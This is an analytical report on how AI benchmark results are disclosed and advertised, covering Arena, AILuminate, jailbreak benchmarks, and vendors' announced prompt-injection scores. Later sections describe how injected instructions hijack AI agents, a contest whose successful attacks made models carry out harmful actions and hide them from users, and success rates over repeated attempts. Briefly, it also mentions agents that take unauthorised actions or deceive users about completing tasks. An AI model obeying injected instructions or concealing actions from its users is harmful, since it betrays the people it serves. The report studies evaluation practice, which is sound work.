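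In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, introduced a rule for vendors that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score of the variant a vendor released would be "provisional" until that variant had 2,000 new votes. The company also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that outsiders could reproduce it.

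Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists two further changes. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to battles involving models that visitors had seen less often. In September, it began labeling a model "preliminary" if the vendor had tested it anonymously before release, even if it was the only variant tested. Buyers can tell from the label that the score may change, but not whether the vendor tried one variant or 27.

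### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired mathematicians to write. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and when it announced its o3 model in December 2024, it cited the model's FrontierMath result as evidence of a breakthrough.

Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. In January 2025 Epoch faced public criticism for waiting so long to disclose OpenAI's funding.

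A promise not to train on the problems matters only if OpenAI had access to them. Branford and Kraft do not show that OpenAI broke this promise, and the o3 score may have been accurate. But anyone who had followed FrontierMath before the announcement would have assumed it had no ties to the vendors. Disclosing the funding would have taken one sentence, and a written agreement would have given outsiders something to check.

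### Announced scores that held up

Epoch has also produced some of the best evidence that vendors report their scores accurately. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on one leading model from each of eight vendors and compared its results with the scores the vendors had announced. Mistral had not announced a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

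| Model | Announced score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is probably rare. Even Maverick's announced score held up.

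The comparison could only have caught large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so an announced score would have had to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high to stand out. Vendors often advertise smaller leads than that. The seven scores that vendors announced themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, a difference that could be due to chance.

Epoch had taken money from one of the vendors it checked, but other researchers can run GPQA and repeat the comparison. More importantly, Epoch checked only scores that vendors had chosen to publish, on a single benchmark. Its results support Chan's view that vendors rarely publish false numbers, but they do not show how many variants or tests a vendor tried before publishing.

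### Arena's rules and owners in late 2026

Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem. Under the version in force in late October 2026, a vendor that wants a model ranked before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The vendor must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

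Arena has also tightened its rules for models that are already public. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a vendor choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, but the October text no longer includes this option.

Arena has done much less about private testing. The table compares the October rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues called for.

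| What the researchers recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the vendor sees the scores of unreleased variants, and it can withdraw them |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, as far as Arena's system can handle them |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
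| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty instead of favouring large vendors | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena has loosened two of its 2025 rules. It used to wait for 3,000 votes before ranking a model, unless the result was clear sooner. The minimum is now 1,000, so luck has more influence on the ranking. Arena has also dropped its promise to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, and now refers to releasing "a fraction of the data".

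The policy does not specify how many new votes a preliminary score needs or whether the old votes still count afterwards. Arena sometimes discards early votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

Arena became a company in April 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. In its announcement, LMArena wrote that "staying neutral" would always be essential to the success of its business. It raised $100 million that May. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's asset management arm led another round in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and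 Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million round in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena makes its money from paid evaluations and that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. The business depends on people trusting the rankings. But Arena would not want to lose the vendors that buy evaluations, which could make it harder to impose rules they dislike.

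Arena launched an Alignment Index alongside its October funding. The index ranks AI agents on safety-related failures in real sessions, such as taking unauthorised actions or deceiving users about having completed a task. The policy on unreleased models makes no exception for safety rankings, so vendors may be able to test several variants on the index too and release the one that looks safest.

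## AILuminate and its rules for advertising a grade, 2024 to 2026

MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, is stricter than Arena with vendors that enter AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. A vendor can practise in private, but it may advertise only a grade that MLCommons has published. When MLCommons launched the benchmark in English in December 2024, AIwire (2024) reported that none of the tested models had advance access to the prompts or to the software that judges the answers. A French version followed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

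### Twelve hazards and two sets of prompts

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides harmful answers into twelve categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and nonviolent crimes. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are hazards only in some settings, such as an app for children.

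MLCommons bought prompts from three suppliers and drew a practice set and an official set from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Vendors use the practice set to look for problems. MLCommons bases its grades on the official set, which it keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on it. Some prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others as if by a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert attacker, and each test consists of one prompt and one answer.

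A panel of AI models rates the answers. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their ratings, because a vendor could use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score even if its system was not perfectly safe.

An answer can pass AILuminate and still do harm. Wrong medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, because MLCommons told its human labellers to ignore accuracy in that category. MLCommons admits in its FAQ that a chatbot that gave no useful answers would also pass, but believes such a system would be an outlier. AILuminate has no equivalent of the false-alarm tests that antivirus labs run.

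### How a violation rate becomes a grade

A system's score, S, is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference score, S*. Every grade except Excellent depends on S*.

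The table shows how many violating answers each grade permits per 10,000 prompts, first if the reference violates the standard 1 percent of the time and then if better small models lower that rate to 0.6 percent. Both rates are hypothetical.

| Grade | Threshold | Reference at 1% | Reference at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S ≤ 0.1% | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Very Good | S* ≤ 0.5 | 11 to 50 | 11 to 30 |
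| Good | 0.5 < S* < 1.5 | 51 to 149 | 31 to 89 |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ S* < 3 | 150 to 299 | 90 to 179 |
| Poor | S* ≥ 3 | 300 or more | 180 or more |

A system with 45 violations would drop from Very Good to Good, and one with 200 from Fair to Poor, although neither system had changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and want it to raise the standard for everyone. That aim is sensible, but it means a grade only describes a system relative to the small open models of its day. MLCommons describes a Good grade as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one on the same page.

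The judges also flag many harmless answers, because MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful ones as possible. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the judges overcount the reference's violations too, which offsets much of the error. The offset is only partial. Suppose the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 1 percent of safe ones. They would count about 120 violations for a system with 20 harmful answers in 10,000, and about 199 for a reference with 100. The true ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a Very Good, but the measured ratio of 0.6 gives only a Good. Even for a perfectly safe system, the judges would count about 100 violations, ten times the limit for Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

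MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English grades of 15 systems from the first version of the benchmark. None is Excellent. Four are Very Good, including two Claude models from Anthropic, and eight are Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer who leaves out the filter gets the lower-graded system. Only OLMo, an older open model that MLCommons included to show how hard the test is, was rated Poor.

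On the French test, MLCommons graded the filtered version of Mistral Large Very Good, while Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from Very Good to Good. The grades alone don't show whether the models behave differently in French or the French reference is easier or harder to beat.

### What a vendor may advertise

Once MLCommons has published a grade, the vendor may link to it or state the overall grade. If it states the grade, it must also give the language, the full name of the benchmark, the version and the exact system. A footnote gives the date the vendor retrieved the result and a trademark notice. The date is useful because MLCommons may correct published results.

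The vendor does not have to give the violation rate or the margin of error, so readers of a compliant advertisement can't work out how many harmful answers to expect.

By allowing only the overall grade, MLCommons does prevent one kind of selection. It also grades each hazard separately, on 1,000 prompts, where luck plays a larger part. Suppose a system is exactly as safe as the reference, and both have a true violation rate of 1 percent on every hazard. The system would average 10 violations per hazard, and would have five or fewer about 6.6 percent of the time. If the reference's measured rate is accurate, that is enough for a Very Good. Over twelve hazards, the chance of at least one undeserved Very Good is

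1 − 0.934^12 ≈ 0.56, or 56 percent.

If vendors could advertise their grade in whichever hazard category they scored best, they would usually have a good result to promote. The rules don't allow this, but vendors can still choose which language's grade to advertise. Mistral could advertise its grade of Very Good in French and omit its grade of Good in English, provided it named the language.

MLCommons also bans any use of the AILuminate name that implies it endorses a company or product. Vendors may compare grades only from the same version and language of AILuminate, and may not compare them with results from any other benchmark. They may combine several AILuminate grades into their own score if they cite each grade and explain the method, but they cannot call the result official.

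The ban on comparing benchmarks stops a vendor from comparing its AILuminate grade with a rival's worse result on a harder test. Researchers also compare benchmarks, partly to learn what each one measures. Desai and colleagues, for example, checked whether 56 benchmarks rank models the same way. Because the ban's wording isn't limited to vendors, read literally it forbids anyone from publishing that kind of check on AILuminate.

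Ghosh and colleagues also require that a system whose grade appears in advertising have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. A vendor that adds a new system prompt has to present the system as untested. This rule would have covered Meta's Maverick entry on Arena. Vendors must also label grades from superseded versions as obsolete. They risk exclusion if they tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics without making it correspondingly safer.

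MLCommons can check compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. If a vendor breaks the rules, even by accident, MLCommons can restrict its use of the trademark, correct the record publicly or permanently ban the system. These penalties resemble MLPerf's, and both depend on someone noticing the violation.

MLCommons has less control over how third parties report the grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states in a chapter summary that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings. It omits the version, language and date there, all of which a vendor would have had to include. But the same summary adds that every tested model did worse under deliberate attack.

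### Banning practice results or labelling them

Vendors are not allowed to publish practice results, but they can circulate them internally if they mark them as unofficial and name the type of test. MLPerf, by contrast, lets companies publish results it has not reviewed if they add the word "unverified".

Stricter rules make sense for safety grades. A vendor can run the practice test on any number of variants and keep the best result, and a buyer could not tell from an "unverified" label how many it had tried. MLCommons advises vendors not to train on the practice prompts, but a vendor that ignored this advice would improve its practice score without making the model much safer. In the offline version of the test, the judge is a publicly available model such as Llama Guard, so a vendor could build the judge into its product. The official test prevents this by keeping its judge secret.

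A reader who has never heard of the practice test could also easily mistake a practice grade for an official one. In MLCommons' own example of an internal message, a fictional model gets a "Very Good" on "the offline practice test", and the word "unofficial" does not appear.

But the ban also applies to people who aren't selling anything. A university lab might run the practice prompts on a popular chatbot and find far more harmful answers than its official grade suggests. Under the guidelines, the lab could not publish that result, though the vendor could keep advertising the grade. The lab could ask for an official test, but it would depend on MLCommons to run it and publish the outcome.

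The scope of the ban is also unclear. MLCommons has released a tenth of the practice set under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the prompts with credit, but the guidelines prohibit publishing results from them. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a narrower rule for the online practice test, under which users cannot publish results with the MLCommons name and trademark. A critic who followed that rule with the open prompts would have trouble giving the credit that the licence requires. Ghosh and colleagues allow scientific papers to report new results from old versions of the benchmark if they also report results from the newest version, but the guidelines do not include this exception.

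Banning only vendors from publishing practice results, and requiring everyone else to label them, would keep most of the protection while restricting critics much less. A vendor could still pay a friendly lab to publish the results, so outsiders would also have to disclose their funding.

MLCommons won't show a vendor which official prompts its system failed, because that would reveal the prompts. If an official grade differs greatly from the practice grade, MLCommons offers to work out why, but the vendor has little evidence of its own to dispute the grade.

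### Three vendors missing from the French results

MLCommons' French results page lists three graded systems and three that qualified for inclusion but opted out: Grok-3-Preview from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and Llama 3.3 49B Nemotron Super from Nvidia. MLCommons says the providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but doesn't specify which provider did which. Readers therefore can't tell whether MLCommons tested a system and left out the grade or never tested it.

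MLCommons at least names the absent systems, which MITRE does not do. Nvidia's opt-out is the most surprising, because the AILuminate paper's first author, Shaona Ghosh, works there. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Nvidia among the organisations that have taken part in the working group, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Vendors influenced the first English results too. MLCommons chose the companies of greatest public interest and worked with each to pick one leading model and one smaller or cheaper model. Companies that sponsored the project could also choose to be included. MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing its open process and its directors' legal duties to the organisation. It adds that vendors have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That may be true, but vendors can have short-term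 incentives, as Qihoo and Tencent did when they tuned their products for antivirus tests.

After the launch, MLCommons announced a policy on which systems it would test. It promised developers notice and a practice test, and said it had weighed this against the need for wide and timely coverage. The online practice test uses the same judges as the official test and about half as many prompts as the full set, and MLCommons calls it a very close approximation. A vendor can therefore have a good idea of its grade before deciding whether to object to publication.

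### When silence is bad news

The standard view in economics is that a buyer should assume the worst about an opt-out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed in a simple model that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose five vendors know their AILuminate grades, one at each level. A buyer who knew the grades would pay $100 for the Excellent system, $80 for the Very Good one, $60 for the Good one, $40 for the Fair one and $20 for the Poor one. If nobody published a grade, the buyer would have to treat all five alike and would offer the average, $60. The Excellent and Very Good vendors would do better by publishing. The remaining three systems are worth $40 on average, so the Good vendor publishes too. That lowers the average to $30, so the Fair vendor also publishes. Only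 the Poor vendor is still silent, and the buyer can infer its grade.

Economists call this unravelling, and it would make disclosure rules unnecessary if it always worked. But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that antifraud laws keep sellers truthful. MLCommons' control of its trademark helps keep vendors truthful, since they cannot simply award themselves a grade.

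Cost is harder to remove. If publishing a grade costs each vendor $25 in fees and staff time, the Excellent and Very Good vendors still do better by publishing, keeping $75 and $55. The Good vendor would keep $35, less than the $40 it gets by staying silent with the two vendors below it. It therefore stays silent, and a buyer who assumes every silent vendor is Poor is wrong about two of the three. The vendors that left MITRE's evaluations cited this kind of cost.

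Unravelling also depends on buyers noticing silence and drawing the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Players with good news revealed it and players with bad news withheld it, as the theory predicts. But many of the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI systems rarely get such feedback, because serious failures are rare.

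In the five-vendor example, suppose publishing is free again, but half the buyers always assume a silent vendor is average and offer $60. If the Fair and Poor vendors both stay silent, the other, sceptical half offer $30, so the average offer is $45. Both vendors gain by staying silent, and the Poor one gets more than twice what its system is worth.

Even a seller with a good rating may choose not to advertise it. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study of restaurants in which those with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while moderately good ones did, to distinguish themselves from lower-rated restaurants. A famous AI company may likewise not advertise a good grade if it feels its reputation is enough.

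Under this theory, buyers therefore have reason to be wary of the three systems missing from the French results, but not to assume that they would have been rated Poor. Tencent may have had little to gain from a French grade, and xAI's system was a preview. Nvidia helped develop the benchmark, so unfamiliarity or indifference is less likely to explain its system's absence.

A published list of opt-outs at least shows buyers which systems have no published grade because the vendor opted out. A column on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose results. MLCommons could do more to help by listing vendors that prohibited testing separately from those that asked it to omit a result. It could also require a vendor that advertises one system's grade to mention any of its other systems that are on the opt-out list. Buyers currently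 have to visit the results page to find them.

### How MLCommons published its jailbreak results

In October 2026 MLCommons released the first full version of a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail what the team published, what it withheld and why.

Maple and colleagues gave vendors almost no say over which systems to test. They ranked open-weight models by recent downloads and took at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. Developers got 14 days' notice. Under the June 2026 version of MLCommons' policy, developers could decline publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two of the ten selected systems dropped out because the hosting service changed what it offered. Maple and colleagues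 named the other eight in the published results, whereas MLCommons had removed the names from an earlier draft release.

The drawback is that the results don't cover the closed models that many customers use. Maple and colleagues left these out because the hosting companies could have kept the secret prompts, and their terms of service might forbid adversarial testing. OpenAI and Google appear in the results only through their open models. MLCommons plans to add closed systems later, when the wider right to opt out could matter more.

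Maple and colleagues published each system's overall grade but withheld the prompts, the code and the details of the judges. They say attackers could use this material and vendors could tune their systems to it. They also withheld each system's results for individual hazards, because they could not yet calculate reliable margins of error. They did report that their judges wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe in a check against human labels. That figure gives readers a reason to be careful with the grades, and vendors' announcements rarely include such a warning.

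Maple and colleagues also disclosed a mistake. They had used one of the tested models to help prepare the test, which may have made that model look worse than it should. They calculated that removing the affected part would not change the model's grade.

MLCommons keeps the full records, but only authorised auditors and researchers can check the withheld evidence. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. Maple and colleagues do not name the reviewer, and MLCommons' members include AI vendors, so readers cannot judge how independent the review was.

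Before publication, MLCommons showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts. Google and OpenAI have both taken part in the working group and had models in the test, so vendors may have seen results before buyers did. Consultation is clearly useful when a careless release could help attackers, and child-safety specialists advised on the most sensitive category. One member organisation proposed that hazard-level results for named systems should come with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted the rule. The rule is reasonable, but it delays the figures most likely to embarrass a particular vendor, and MLCommons has not disclosed which member proposed it.

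## How AI companies announce safety results, 2025 and 2026

MLCommons decides which AILuminate grades a vendor may advertise, but vendors alone decide which tests to mention in their launch announcements. Most of the tests they choose never appear in a competitor's announcements.

### Tests that only one company mentions

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 companies and research groups. They read press releases and company blogs but not system cards, because they wanted to know how developers advertise to the general public. They found 231 different benchmarks. One of the three sorted these by what each benchmark's creators say it measures, and all three then discussed the results.

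Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39 percent) appeared in only one model's announcement. The most common, a mathematics exam called AIME 2025, appeared in 47 percent of announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16 percent. Someone comparing two new models might therefore find a few shared scores in mathematics and science, but little else.

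The tests also change quickly. About 28 percent of the benchmarks had come out in 2025, and 72 percent in the last three years. Some turnover is healthy, since a test stops being useful once every model gets nearly full marks. But a company can also drop a test because its new model did badly on it, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Baack and colleagues looked at only one year, so they could not measure how often companies drop tests from year to year.

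Companies may describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 54 percent of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes classed it as a reasoning test, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had helped create. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself.

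Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety in any of the announcements, and specifically none for prompt injection, a way of hijacking AI agents. However, Anthropic published a chart of prompt injection results when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The announcement's text doesn't name the benchmark behind the chart, which may be why the researchers didn't count it. Their finding is still striking, since these companies often talk about safety.

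### Safety coverage in 2024 and since

Published safety results were already patchy in 2024. That year, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, looked for results for 24 well-known models on five safety benchmarks, published by either the developer or the benchmark's creators. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark had a full evaluation, and nine more had one for an earlier version of the model. Thirteen models had no results on any of the benchmarks, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Anthropic's four models accounted for ten of the 17 full evaluations but had no results on two of the five benchmarks.

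Kaiyom and colleagues then filled the gaps by running all 24 models on all five benchmarks, so the models could be compared even if their vendors had not chosen the same tests.

Anthropic, at least, now publishes far more. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on subjects including child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections and the misuse of AI agents. It also includes BBQ, one of the five benchmarks in the 2024 survey. But the card helps buyers compare companies less than its length suggests. Only one of the seven tests in the chapter on agent safety includes other companies' models. That test covers prompt injection and was built with the security firm Gray Swan, whose earlier test was the basis for Anthropic's 2025 claim.

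### The claim for Claude Opus 4.5

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, which the agent may obey as if its user had written it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) called the new model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model".

The chart under that sentence gave the attack success rate for five models after one, ten and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) wrote out the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The first two percentage columns below come from the chart, and the rest are calculated from them.

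| Attempts | Opus 4.5 fails | Gemini 3 Pro fails | Gap in points | Gemini's failures relative to Opus's | Opus's successes relative to Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 12.5% | 7.8 | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 33.6% | 60.7% | 27.1 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 63.0% | 92.0% | 29.0 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |

Opus 4.5 did better at every attempt count, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Gemini failed 2.7 times as often after one attempt and 1.5 times as often after 100. The second ratio could not have exceeded 1.6, because Opus 4.5 failed 63 percent of the time and no model can fail more than 100 percent of the time. Over the same range, the gap in percentage points almost quadrupled. If Anthropic had counted successes instead of failures, it could have said that Opus 4.5 withstood 100 attempts 4.6 times as often as Gemini.

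A buyer can't tell from these ratios whether Opus 4.5 is safe enough to use, because a model that fails 63 percent of the time can still be the best available. Willison made this point on launch day, noting that single attempts still worked about one time in 20 and that ten attempts raised the rate to one in three. Willison advised developers to assume that a motivated attacker will get through and to design their applications accordingly.

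The most relevant attempt count depends on how many chances an attacker gets. If 1,000 agents running Opus 4.5 each read the same poisoned page once, about 47 would obey it at the single-attempt rate, compared with 125 of 1,000 running Gemini 3 Pro. That assumes the page is as dangerous as the average attack in the test, which is pessimistic because Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models. The 100-attempt rate is a closer match for an attacker who can keep trying against one company's assistant.

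### Why the rate after 100 attempts was not 99 percent

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7 percent chance of working, regardless of what had happened before, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.992, or 99 percent.

For ten attempts, the same calculation gives 38 percent, fairly close to the 33.6 percent Gray Swan measured. But for 100 attempts, the calculated rate is far above the measured 63 percent.

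The likely reason is that some things are much harder to make a model do than others. The 4.7 percent is an average over easy and hard cases. Once an attacker has failed many times, the case is probably a hard one, so further attempts are less likely than average to work.

The results for Opus 4.5 are close to what we would expect if no attack ever worked in 37 percent of cases and each attempt had a 7.5 percent chance of working in the other 63 percent. Under those assumptions, the expected success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts are 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. Real cases probably don't divide so neatly. A similar split for Gemini 3 Pro gives an expected rate of 71 percent after ten attempts, well above the measured 60.7 percent.

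A buyer therefore can't use a single-attempt rate to work out the risk from repeated attacks. A rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt is consistent with anything from 4.7 to 99 percent for 100 attempts. Anthropic published all three figures in the announcement, including the one that made its model look worst. The chart would still have been accurate with only the first figure, but it would have been much less informative.

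### From the system card to the headlines

Anthropic's claim covered the rest of the industry, but its chart included only two models from other companies, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The other three were Anthropic's own. Anthropic may well have been right about the models it left out, but the chart had no data on them.

All five models in the chart were also using "thinking", a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the faster mode, without extended thinking, as the default. In a separate test in which the model operated a computer, no attack worked against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. In the default mode, the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts was 28.6 percent, or 14.3 percent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Anthropic labelled the bars in its chart "Thinking", but readers would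 have to know that the mode can affect the results to see why the label mattered. Anthropic still disclosed more than Qihoo 360 had told its customers about the antivirus engine they were missing.

The system card has two charts from Gray Swan's test. One covers only instructions hidden in outside material, and the other adds attacks typed directly to the model, which worked more often against all the models. The title of the announcement's chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", doesn't make clear which set of attacks it covers. Opus 4.5 came first on both charts, so the claim holds either way, but the size of its lead might depend on which attacks are included.

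Anthropic was more cautious in the card than in the announcement. It wrote that it was sharing the findings to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved", and that determined attackers would probably do better than the test suggests. It also warned that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and reported results against attackers that adapt to the model. Buyers need qualifications like these, but they were in a document of more than 150 pages.

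Press coverage varied. IT Brief Australia quoted Anthropic's claim word for word. The Decoder's headline said that Claude Opus 4.5 "resists prompt injections better than rivals" but "still falls to ...", and its article gave all three rates. VentureBeat gave the same rates but wrongly attributed them to a coding test. It compared them with an older Claude model's 70 percent rate, which did come from a coding test, with 200 attempts. Opus 4.5's rate on that test was 10 percent, so VentureBeat's conclusion that the new model was about seven times better at coding was correct for that test, but the Opus 4.5 figures it printed came from a different one.

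### Claude Opus 5 and a different test

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The safety section of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with the company's own automated audit, which found Opus 5 to be its "most aligned model to date". The announcement's text doesn't mention Gray Swan. In a post that Willison (2026) reprinted, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the prompt injection results excited him more than any other score and were "a bit buried in the system card".

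According to the system card, an attacker who gets 15 attempts succeeds 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 63.0 percent figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a different test with a different number of attempts, so comparing it with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5 does not show that the problem has shrunk thirtyfold.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
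|---|---|---|
| Test | Agent Red Teaming (ART) | Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) |
| Attempts reported | 1, 10 and 100 | 1, 10 and 15 |
| Success on one attempt | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Success on the most attempts reported | 63.0% | 2.0% |
| Who selected the attacks and ran the test | Gray Swan | "We", in Anthropic's wording |

Anthropic says it retired ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. That is a good reason, and it suggests that the models had improved. The new test also includes more realistic tasks. But its results can't be compared directly with those from 2025, and they no longer include a figure for 100 attempts.

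It is possible to estimate the range in which that missing figure would fall. If the attempts on each task are random draws, the rate after 100 attempts cannot be lower than the 2.0 percent after 15. It is highest if all tasks are equally hard, in which case it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(100/15) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

Even 13 percent would be a good result compared with Anthropic's rivals, but it would look less impressive in an advertisement than 2.

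The change in the last row of the table also matters. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that Gray Swan had chosen the attacks and measured the results. In 2026 it wrote that "we selected 1,130 attacks" and "we evaluated Claude models". Taken literally, the 2026 wording means that Anthropic chose the attacks and tested its own models. Anthropic may have been writing loosely about a joint project, since it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, other AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. If Gray Swan did not review the results, MLPerf's rules would require the word "unverified" next to each of them.

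Anthropic did disclose that it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some. If anything, this put Claude at a disadvantage. It also warned that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because contestants had used that model to develop the attacks. Anthropic could also have reported a larger multiple. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5, which is the ratio after 15 attempts. After a single attempt, the rates were 3.1 and 0.2 percent, a ratio of about 15.

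Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted the paragraph with these results but none of the qualifications.

### One model with two very different scores

The new test grew out of a public contest, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its answer to the user concealed what had happened. A program checked the action, and an AI judge checked the answer.

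Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time in the contest, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's announcement gave a single-attempt rate of 4.7 percent for the same model. The contest rate counts every attempt, including those by beginners, and an attack usually had to be concealed to count as a success. In the contest, the model also ran without extended thinking. The rate in the announcement comes from attacks that Gray Swan selected because they had worked before. Both rates can be correct, and a vendor that wanted to report a low rate could quote the contest.

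Several companies with models in the contest helped run it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the tasks, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result, 8.5 percent, and Dziemian and colleagues don't name Google as a collaborator. This doesn't show that the contest was unfair to Google, because the organisers hid the models' names from contestants, and the companies that helped also had to accept a paper reporting that all of their models were vulnerable.

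The companies involved also received the attacks on their own models. They can use these to make their products safer, which is one of the contest's aims. But as with prompts from Arena, training on these attacks may raise a company's score on similar tests more than it improves its models' resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

### The best model on some tests

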